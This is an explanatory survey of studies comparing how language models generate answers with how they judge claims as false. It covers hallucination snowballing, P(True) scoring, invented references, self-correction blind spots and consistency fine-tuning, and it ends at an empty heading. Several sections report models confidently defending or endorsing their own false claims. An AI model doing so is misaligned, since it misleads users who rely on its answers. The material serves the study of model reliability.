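# Gaps between what language models generate and what they can recognize as false

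## What is compared when a model makes a claim and then judges it?

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions by producing one word or word fragment at a time. Such models sometimes state something false, then deny the same statement when asked about it separately. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not a prime number because it factors as 3 × 3577. In a new session, the same model correctly answered that 3 does not divide 10733. The product 3 × 3577 is actually 10731, and 10733 is prime. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collects this case and many like it.

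A false statement of this sort is most often called a "hallucination". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, uses "confabulation" instead and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for comparing claims with judgments. It covers only specific false statements that a model presents as fact with no sign of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) limits "confabulation" further, to errors that no rewording of the question corrects, and calls the correctable ones "semantic illusions".

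### Two computations on the same parameters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text in front of it, its context, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

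Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has just produced. The parameters stay the same throughout. These are the numbers that training fixed, and any stored facts must be in them.

Generation means producing an answer to an open question token by token. Verification means judging whether a given candidate answer or claim is true, usually by choosing between two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No".

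GPT-4 began its reply about 10733 with "No", before writing out any divisions. With "No" in the context, the most likely continuation was a reason for it, and the natural reason for calling a number composite is a pair of factors. Asking whether 3 divides 10733 gives the same model different text, with no earlier answer to justify. It is also a much easier question, since it takes one division, while a person using trial division would have to try all 27 primes from 2 to 103 to establish that 10733 is prime. Zhang and colleagues also argue from complexity theory that, unless standard conjectures fail, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) cannot determine whether large enough numbers are prime in the single step that produces its first token.

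A fresh context is a new session that contains the claim but not the conversation that led to it. It removes the earlier verdict and any pull towards agreeing with it, but it doesn't change the model's parameters or the habits it learned in training, such as a readiness to go along with whatever a user proposes. Authorship matters less than one might expect, because language models typically have no explicit way to tell tokens they produced from tokens someone else supplied, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The wording often changes along with the context. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each factor in its sentence about 3 × 3577 separately, without showing it the whole sentence, so part of the improvement may come from an easier question.

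### Scoring a checker

Two rates describe how well a model, or any other checker, judges claims. The detection rate, D, is the share of false claims that the checker rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true claims that it rejects. Neither means much without the other. If 90 of 100 claims are false, a checker that answers "no" to everything judges 90 correctly, while one that rejects 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones judges 80 correctly. The first checker has a D of 100%, but its F is also 100%, so its answers don't distinguish false claims from true ones.

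| Checker | False claims rejected (of 90) | True claims rejected (of 10) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Discriminating | 72 | 2 | 80% | 80% |

The checker that always answers "no" catches every falsehood and has the better plain accuracy, but its verdict carries no information because it would be the same for any claim. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the success rates on false and true claims, ½ × [D + (1 − F)]. A checker that ignores the claim scores 50%, whether it always rejects, always accepts or tosses a coin. This matters when interpreting GPT-4's denial, because Zhang and colleagues report how many wrong claims the models rejected but give no false-alarm rate. On their prime numbers, a model that denied every proposed factor would have scored perfectly.

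The opposite habit, accepting everything, distorts a different measure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's verdict agrees with its own answer. Their opening example is ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then wrongly labelled "7+8=15" false. A judgment that contradicts the model's own answer is a generator–validator inconsistency, whichever of the two is right. Since a model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, Li and colleagues had the model produce deliberately wrong answers for some tasks and choose between two options in random order for others. A model that always gives the same verdict then scores about 50%. Even a perfect score would not show that the model's answers are true, because a model can consistently endorse its own false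 answers.

Some experiments use a graded verdict instead of a yes or no. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. In the version that Kadavath and colleagues used, the prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, then lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability of the first option. A cut-off turns this probability into a verdict, for instance by rejecting every answer below 0.5. Raising the cut-off catches more falsehoods but also rejects more truths, so the detection rate depends partly on the cut-off chosen. P(True) also depends on the prompt's format. Without worked examples, it was typically near 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were correct.

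The generation–verification gap is the difference between a model's accuracy at producing answers and its accuracy at judging them, on the same facts or problems. The subtraction needs care. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones, so a model with no relevant knowledge would show a gap of nearly 50 points. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore subtract whatever a checker would earn by always giving the likelier verdict. If α is the share of false candidates, the corrected score is

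(1 − α)(1 − F) + αD − max(α, 1 − α).

The discriminating checker in the table scores 30 points above the trivial strategy when half the claims are false, but 10 points below it when 90% are false.

The checker can still be useful to someone who wants a true answer out of many attempts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the improvement in a model's average output after filtering or reweighting that output by a checker's scores. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. (The paper counts an accepted falsehood as a "false positive", so its false-positive rate is 1 − D.) The discriminating checker accepts 8 truths and 18 falsehoods, so about 31% of the claims it accepts are true, compared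 with 10% of all the claims. That roughly triples the share of true answers, although rejecting every claim would still give more correct verdicts.

How well a model detects false claims also depends on which claims it is given. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model will reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London." A model's own errors are likely to be plausible, like the London claim, because the same parameters that made the error probable also do the checking. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A high detection rate on falsehoods supplied by an experimenter may therefore overstate how well a model detects its own.

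### Recall, calculation and taste

Davidson and colleagues divide generation–verification gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, as groundwork for a study of how training produces the factual kind.

For factual claims, the gap is between recall and recognition. Psychologists have long studied the same difference in people, who may pick a name from a list that they could not have produced unaided. For a language model, recognition ends in a choice among a few tokens, whereas recall requires getting a whole sequence right out of the full vocabulary. But recognition still depends on stored knowledge, because a model that has never stored the link between Paris and France cannot derive it from the sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

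Song and colleagues had models of the Qwen-2 family filter their own answers to 3,610 factual questions. The improvement stayed below one percentage point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and also found smaller gains from checking on questions of general or specialist knowledge than on mathematics and logic. They argue that this is because verifying an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Davidson and colleagues, however, report models that verify facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. These findings are compatible because Song's team filtered a model's own answers, whereas Davidson's team supplied the candidates from outside, and the gap Davidson's team describes occurs when a model has seen a fact too few times in training.

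A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a large number is much faster than finding them. In generalized Sudoku, every known solving method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the grid, while checking a finished grid takes polynomial time. A particular model may still be unable to carry out a check that is easy in principle. On four-by-four Sudoku, Song and colleagues found that filtering raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for the largest Qwen-2 model, which had solved only 9% of the puzzles, but by almost nothing for the three smaller models.

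*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, compares three models' success at writing correct solution steps with their success at marking those same steps, using human annotators as the standard. All three scored higher at marking. A model that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps it had written correctly, so the higher marking scores can't come from approving everything. The always-"no" problem remains in a milder form, because a model that rejected every step would score higher at marking only if fewer than half its steps were correct.

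Aesthetic gaps concern quality, which has no ground truth, so detections and false alarms cannot be counted. A reader can recognize great prose without being able to write it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without matching it. Davidson and colleagues suppose that such judgments draw on training data too diffuse to trace.

We can therefore infer little about one kind of gap from evidence of another. GPT-4 can reject 3 as a factor using only arithmetic it does when asked, so this doesn't show whether it would catch a false birthplace, which it can't check by calculation. A model that remembers facts unreliably may still be excellent at checking proofs. Averages across tasks can hide these differences when the tasks are as varied as those of Li and colleagues, whose six include sums, trivia questions and rewriting a sentence to be funnier.

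### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation of a confabulation is missing knowledge, meaning that the model's parameters do not contain the fact. Another is failed recall, meaning that they contain the fact but the question does not bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. In its example, a model can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot name the band when asked who played their first gig there. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model supplies it in most attempts after reading the source text up to the point where the answer would appear, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question that replaces it. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four questions about it most of the time, with two wordings in each direction.

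A different kind of cause is a misdirected objective, where training or the immediate context favors something other than truth, such as guessing, coherence with earlier text or persuasion. Next-token prediction already allows this because, as NIST notes, the same statistical process produces both accurate and inaccurate statements.

The explanations lead to different expectations under four tests.

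| Test | Missing knowledge | Failed recall | Misdirected objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the claim in a fresh context | Rejects true and false candidates at similar rates | Rejects far more false ones, because the candidate acts as a cue | Rejects far more false ones, if the new session removes the pressure |
| Rephrasing the question | No wording produces the right answer | Some wording does | Helps only where the new wording relieves the pressure |
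| Offering "I don't know" | Abstains, if the model registers the lack | Errors may persist, since the offer supplies no cue | Confabulation falls, if the offer makes abstention an acceptable reply |
| Making errors costlier than abstention | Fewer false statements, no more correct ones | Little gain in correct answers without extra search | Fewer false statements from unchanged knowledge |

The table makes these predictions look sharper than they are, mainly because it is possible to recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Someone who is sure that a poet lived in the nineteenth century can reject 1950 as the year of birth without knowing the actual year. Similarly, GPT-4's denial that 3 divides 10733 does not settle whether some other number does. So a model with no stored answer may still reject crude falsehoods at a high rate from partial knowledge alone. Failed recall becomes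 the better explanation only when the model produces the correct answer under some other condition or reliably picks it out from close alternatives.

Rephrasing a question can miss knowledge a model has or credit it with knowledge it lacks. Kim and colleagues treat knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting yields the right answer. They acknowledge that trying more wordings can only reclassify errors from uncorrectable to correctable, so a model that keeps failing may still store the fact. A single correct answer, however, might be luck. In their tests, the median rate of correct answers across 30 paraphrases was only 17% for one model and 13% for the other, well short of the majority that Calderon and colleagues require.

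More than one of the explanations can apply at once, and an experiment with the third test suggests that this is common. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two small open models, from the Llama and Gemma families. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations in the paper's narrow sense, meaning that the model was wrong under every condition and never hedged. Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" cut that share to 4% and raised the share in which the model expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. The share of correctable errors barely changed, from 62% to 64%. Because a persistent error no longer counts as confabulation if the model expresses doubt under even one condition, the instruction would probably have less effect on a single response to a user. Still, most of these persistent errors seem to come from missing or inaccessible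 knowledge combined with a prompt that encouraged the model to answer anyway.

The 10733 case also mixes causes, though it doesn't fit the memory-based explanations well. A model is more likely to work out whether a five-digit number is prime than to recall it, and GPT-4 had not worked this out when it wrote "No". Consistency with that first word can explain the factors that followed, but not the "No" itself.

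## Do models reject their own false claims when asked afresh?

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could judge their own answers. The four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, had learned only to predict text, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Each model answered trivia questions, filled in missing words, did arithmetic, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short Python functions. The researchers sampled each answer from the model's own probabilities, then put the question and answer into a new prompt and measured P(True), the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. Some answers were right, so a model couldn't do well by calling everything false.

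The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But the comparison measures how often accepted answers are correct, not how many false answers the model catches. It also pools answers to different questions, so a low P(True) may partly reflect a hard question rather than a fault in the particular answer.

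The choice of cut-off also mattered. With only six general-purpose examples in the prompt, the largest model gave right answers a noticeably higher P(True) than wrong ones. But nearly all its sums scored above 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted almost every wrong sum. Adding examples from the task itself mainly corrected the scale of the scores and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

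The model's judgments improved when the prompt also showed five answers it had generated for the same question. In one example, the model sees a list that names James Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice, then judges whether Monroe was the third US president. Seeing other attempts helped with short answers but less with code and written solutions, perhaps because two attempts at a long answer seldom match.

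### A verdict first, reasons afterwards

Chat assistants often give an answer and then defend it, and Zhang and colleagues designed a 2023 experiment to study this. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The correct answer was again always no. To defend a wrong answer, a model has to invent something specific, such as a factor, a senator's education or a flight.

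ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96%. Both were often wrong. The researchers then extracted the supporting claim from each wrong answer, by hand for flights and with ChatGPT's help for factors and senators' names, and asked the same model about it in a new session. They asked about each factor separately. For senators, they asked whether the person had represented the state and whether the person had attended the college. For flights, they gave the model the full list of flights again.

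The table shows how many wrong answers contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. The "step by step" rows come from a repeat in which the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question.

| Model and prompt | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, direct | 396 of 410 (97%) | 125 of 339 (37%) | 98 of 153 (64%) |
| GPT-4, direct | 417 of 442 (94%) | 346 of 374 (93%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
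| ChatGPT, step by step | 123 of 139 (88%) | 0 of 2 | no errors |
| GPT-4, step by step | 20 of 21 (95%) | 35 of 37 (95%) | no errors |

With the direct prompt, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, averaged over the three sets. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT's senators, but 98 of 153 is 64%, which would lower its average to 66%.) Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "hallucination snowballing", in which a model commits to a wrong answer early, then generates text that fits that answer, including errors it would not otherwise make. The 2024 conference version added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94% of its incorrect claims. Zhang and colleagues also found that snowballing persisted under beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations open while generating.

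GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly with the direct prompt, when tossing a coin would have got 50%, so its first word must have favoured the wrong answer. For primes, this makes sense. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, and only about 28% of those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so "No" is the better guess for a model that hasn't done the division. The test contained no composite numbers, for which "No" would have been right.

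### Were the rejections informed?

The researchers fixed the correct answer for each set, so all the claims they extracted from wrong answers were false. They report no matching test with true claims. That omission matters most for primes, where a model could reject false factors just by habitually answering "no". ChatGPT clearly had no such habit, since it failed to reject 63% of its false factors. GPT-4 rejected 93% of its own, which could reflect either competent division or a tendency to answer "no".

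In answer to one senator question, GPT-4 said that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, which is true, and had attended the University of Pennsylvania, which is false. In the new session it confirmed the first claim and denied the second. So GPT-4 didn't deny everything in this case, but the paper doesn't count how often the models confirmed the true half of such a claim. A proper control would ask the models, in the same format, about true factors, real flights and senators' actual colleges.

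The flight questions are informative even without a control, because the prompt listed every flight, so missing knowledge can't explain why a model invented one. Finding a route takes several steps, and the models had given their answer before taking any of them. Testing whether a number is prime also takes calculation. Two of the three sets therefore mostly show what happens when a model answers before doing the calculation, and they reveal little about facts it has to remember.

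The step-by-step results support this reading. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, with no change in its parameters. It improved most on the senator questions, perhaps because it could now go through a state's senators one at a time. However, the correct answer to these questions was always "no", so a model that simply became more skeptical would also have improved.

When GPT-4 reasoned first, its snowballed errors fell from 72% of all questions to under 4%, though 55 of its 58 remaining errors (95%) still involved snowballing. The remaining errors often began with a false step in the reasoning. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had only two. It then listed a third flight that didn't exist, which it could reject in a separate session.

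GPT-4 confirmed some of its false claims in a new session. For example, it named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College. When the researchers asked again, it confirmed this and gave a graduation year, although Smith never attended Dartmouth. GPT-4 confirmed about a quarter of its false claims about senators, a much larger share than for flights or primes. The reason may be missing or wrong information in the model's memory, though a tendency to agree would have the same effect.

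Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, later tested remembered facts with questions that a model can't get right just by saying "no". They asked small open models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept wrong answers only if the model's own replies contradicted them and, as a control, kept right answers that the replies confirmed. The experiment shows that models can state a false answer while storing facts that rule it out, but because of this selection it can't show how often fresh questions expose an error.

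Each model was then allowed to continue writing after its answer. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and question type. They seldom took back right answers, and 77% to 99% of the answers they took back were wrong.

Yang and Jia found evidence that models mostly represent their wrong answers as correct just after giving them, rather than recognizing them as wrong and continuing for the sake of consistency. This happened even though nothing in the questions favored a false answer, as a reward for persuasion might. The evidence came from probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. These probes had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on other question sets. Applied just after the model's own answer, they judged its correctness poorly but were much better at predicting whether the model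 would retract it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. The signal the probes read therefore influences retraction but is only loosely related to whether an answer is true.

### Invented references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used real references that the models had generated as control cases, giving the models true claims to judge. They asked each model for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a reference as invented if a Bing search for its exact title found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each expert's judgments matched the Bing results for at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60%, and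 GPT-3 and three Llama 2 models between 66% and 77%.

The researchers compared two ways of checking whether a title is real. A direct query asks the model whether the reference exists. They used three wordings, repeated each one ten times and took the share of "yes" replies as the score. An indirect query asks the model who wrote the work. They asked this in three separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The indirect method follows advice to detectives to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. If the model has stored a record of the work, it should name the same authors each time, but it will probably name different ones for a title it invented. A general tendency to say "yes" affects this method less because the model has to supply names.

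Agrawal and colleagues plotted the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off and summarized the results by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the area was 0.887 for the best direct query and 0.878 for the indirect one. The indirect query did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

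If the scores for real and invented titles follow bell curves of equal width, 0.887 means that some cut-off would reject about 80% of the invented titles but also 20% of the real ones. Applying that cut-off to GPT-4's list would reduce the share of invented titles from 47% to about 18%.

The indirect query fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and then, in all three sessions, named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error, flagging a real work as invented, occurs when the model hasn't stored the work's authors.

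Missing knowledge and a prompt that favored a full list probably both contributed to the invented references. Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, the problem may lie in how it generates text, not in its training, but this is only partly convincing. An invented paper has no authors to recall, so inconsistent names are a sign of missing knowledge, and the queries show that this can be detected from the model's replies. The original prompt also asked only for five existing titles, which discouraged the model from listing just the two or three it had stored.

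Newer models vary widely on a similar task. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, had twelve models judge bibliographic entries without looking anything up. The real entries came mostly from papers at major machine learning conferences, and the researchers made many of the false ones by altering real entries. Five of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
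|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught the same share of false entries, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected 70% of the genuine ones. A test that reports only detection, like the snowballing experiment, would have scored them equally. Most of the models also rejected too many papers published after their training data ended, so missing knowledge can lead a model to reject a true claim. The models had not generated the false entries themselves.

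### What a new session adds

The snowballing experiment changed both the context and the question, and later work helps to separate the two.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, varied only who appeared to have made an error. Although a language model can't recognize its own tokens as such, chat software marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which this success rate falls when the error is in the model's own reply:

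blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (success rate with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. With a blind spot this large, a model that recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21 of 100 in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, so the models often could have corrected themselves but didn't. Tsui attributes this to training conversations that rarely show an assistant correcting itself.

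However, Tsui had planted these errors. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge. GPT-4's 87% in the snowballing experiment looks exceptional by comparison, probably in part because the false claims there were easy to check.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of a new session on a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model reviewed each piece either in a session that included the history of its production or in a new one that contained only the finished piece. It found 27% of the errors in new sessions and 28% with the history present. New-session reviews raised fewer complaints that matched no planted error, 3.1 per piece against 4.2. The F1 score,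 which balances the share of errors found against the share of complaints that were right, was 28.6% for new sessions and 27.1% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second review in the original session did worse, with an F1 of 21.7%, significantly below that of a review in a new session. The study is small, though, and the model reviewed in English in the new sessions but in Korean in the original ones. Song also excluded one run because its records were unreliable. Had it been included, the new session would have done significantly better than a single review in the original one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses these data, likewise finds no significant difference between a review in a new session and a single review in the original one.

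Clearing the conversation may therefore help little when the model has to find the errors in a long piece by itself. The model can judge one claim more easily, but someone first has to choose which claim to ask about. The claim's wording can also change as it moves between systems. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a four-stage chain of AI agents, from a raw fact to an edited conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points along the way.

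### Errors in long answers and conversations

The original snowballing questions had short answers, and the researchers only conjectured that snowballing also happens in longer text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split long answers from open models into separate claims and checked each one. In the Qwen3 family, a false claim raised the risk that the next claim would be false, by a factor that went from 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in one with 8 billion.

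The larger model was still more accurate than the smallest. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The implied rates after a false claim are about 50% for the larger model and about 80% for the smallest. False claims could also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims, but difficulty can still vary within an answer.

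Chakrabarti found stronger evidence that errors spread by intervening as the model wrote. When a stronger model adjusted the choice of tokens where the two models' probabilities differed sharply, false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Some of this improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti also found that the later false claims in a run had 28% to 34% less semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. Methods that look for disagreement between attempts, such as the indirect query, may therefore miss more of these later errors.

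*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination in conversations with several turns. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and another language model writes two follow-up questions for each. Except in programming, the model under test must cite sources, and an automated judge looks them up. The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support what the model wrote. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the rates were 54% and 38%. Invented references accounted for a minority of these failures. On research questions without web search, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, while 84% had content that the source didn't support.

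Hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine, and fell for programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they report that in conversations about research, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) of the wrong references from the first turn came back later. Most wrong references did not return, so copying can explain only part of the increase. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The researchers suggest that programming conversations improved because the questions became narrower, but in the other subjects narrower questions could have required more obscure details. Asking the same follow-up questions in a fresh context, without the earlier answers, would help separate these explanations.

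In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues did use standalone questions. They wrote 350 short ones, some about papers and artworks that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the fictitious items and more likely to confabulate about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which makes guessing worthwhile, while a fictitious one leaves none. If so, asking afresh should expose an invented paper more readily than a false detail about an obscure real one. However, the researchers wrote the fictitious titles, and a model may be more likely to treat a title it invented itself as familiar.

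## How often do a model's answers and its judgments contradict each other?

Asking a model about its own claim in a new session can expose an error, but sometimes the new judgment is wrong. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, correctly gives "fruit" as the likeliest next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The model also correctly judges that a poodle is a mammal, yet gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of", probably because "dog" is more natural there. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use these two cases to argue that answers and judgments can disagree in either direction.

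### Four combinations of giving and accepting an answer

Suppose a model is asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter. It may or may not answer with a particular name, and it may or may not accept that name when asked whether it is correct. Each combination suggests something different depending on whether the name is right.

| The model | If the name is wrong ("John") | If the name is right ("Walter") |
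|---|---|---|
| Gives it and accepts it | Missing knowledge, or a false belief stored in place of the fact | Knowledge that both questions reach |
| Gives it but rejects it | Misdirected objective, if the open question favored any answer over none; failed recall, if seeing "John" brings back "Walter" | A faulty judgment, or a lucky guess |
| Doesn't give it but accepts it | Missing knowledge and a readiness to accept what the prompt offers | Failed recall, or a preference for another correct answer |
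| Neither gives it nor accepts it | Enough knowledge to rule it out, or a habit of rejecting | Missing knowledge |

Gemma wrongly judged a correct answer about olives. The poodle case is probably not failed recall, though it looks like it, because a model can encode the fact that a poodle is a mammal and still complete the sentence with a better ending.

Agreement between a model's answers and its judgments is a poor measure of accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each paired with one plausible wrong answer. It gives the wrong answer to 40 of them, and later accepts 25 of those answers and rejects 15. Of the 60 wrong answers it didn't give, it accepts 12 and rejects 48. It therefore rejects 63% of the wrong answers overall, but only 37.5% of those it gave, compared with 80% of those it didn't. Its answers and judgments agree in 73 cases, but in 25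 of those both are wrong.

### Rates of agreement, and training to raise them

Li and colleagues define generator–validator consistency as the percentage of cases in which a model's answer and its later judgment agree. In their trivia test, the generator prompt asks for one correct and one misleading answer to a question, such as "Walter" and "John" for Willis's first name. A separate validator prompt then shows the model both answers in random order and asks which is correct. The model is consistent if it picks the answer it originally gave as correct, even if that answer is wrong.

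The table gives the results from June 2023. In the equation task, the model had to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total. In the persona task, it had to write in character even when the assignment conflicted with the character's views. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 95.3% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
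| Style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Sums | 75.6% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Equations | 62.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Persona | 52.0% | 79.6% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
| Average | 75.8% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 59.9% |

(Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, on which it scored 51.6%.)

GPT-4 was the most consistent model on trivia but close to chance on personas. Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to write as a gun control advocate wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, then correctly attributed the text to a supporter of the Second Amendment. The model's error was in its answer, whereas ChatGPT's error was in its judgment when it denied that 7 + 8 = 15.

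Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. Their method, consistency fine-tuning, collects a model's answers and its judgments of them, without information about which are true. It discards pairs in which the judgment contradicts the answer and trains the model to reproduce the rest. The fine-tuned model then generates new pairs for another round. Over three rounds, Alpaca-30B's average consistency rose from 65% to 86%, then 93%, then 94%. (It started above the 60% in the table because the model now reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks.) When the researchers trained on all the pairs, consistency stayed at about 63%.

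The effect on accuracy was more uneven. This table compares the original model with the one after three rounds.

| Task | Consistency | Accuracy of judgments | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 62.9 → 96.5 | 74.3 → 82.9 | 66.8 → 72.7 |
| Equations | 71.2 → 97.0 | 97.0 → 96.3 | 44.1 → 47.5 |
| Persona | 49.0 → 98.0 | 81.7 → 99.6 | 41.8 → 83.7 |
| Trivia | 79.9 → 96.4 | 65.4 → 69.6 | 66.3 → 67.5 |
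| Style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 75.4 → 85.3 | 89.2 → 88.4 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 85.7 → 96.7 | 75.4 → 83.7 |

Discarding pairs in which the model's answer and judgment disagree can improve accuracy, because an answer is more likely to be right when the model also judges it correct. On trivia, answers in consistent pairs were correct about 10 percentage points more often than those in inconsistent pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that generating and judging both improve when they have different strengths, as with personas. When one is much stronger, only the weaker one improves.

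On trivia, the task closest to factual confabulation, most of the gain was in agreement rather than accuracy. After training, the model was consistent on 96.4% of questions but answered only 67.5% correctly. If both figures describe the same questions, the model must have endorsed its own wrong answer on at least 29% of them, compared with a minimum of 14% before training. (The scoring may have counted some differently worded answers as wrong.) The contrast was sharper on the equation task, where consistency stayed at 97% between the second and third rounds while the share of correct solutions fell from 62.5% to 47.5%.

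### Comparing scores across all the candidates

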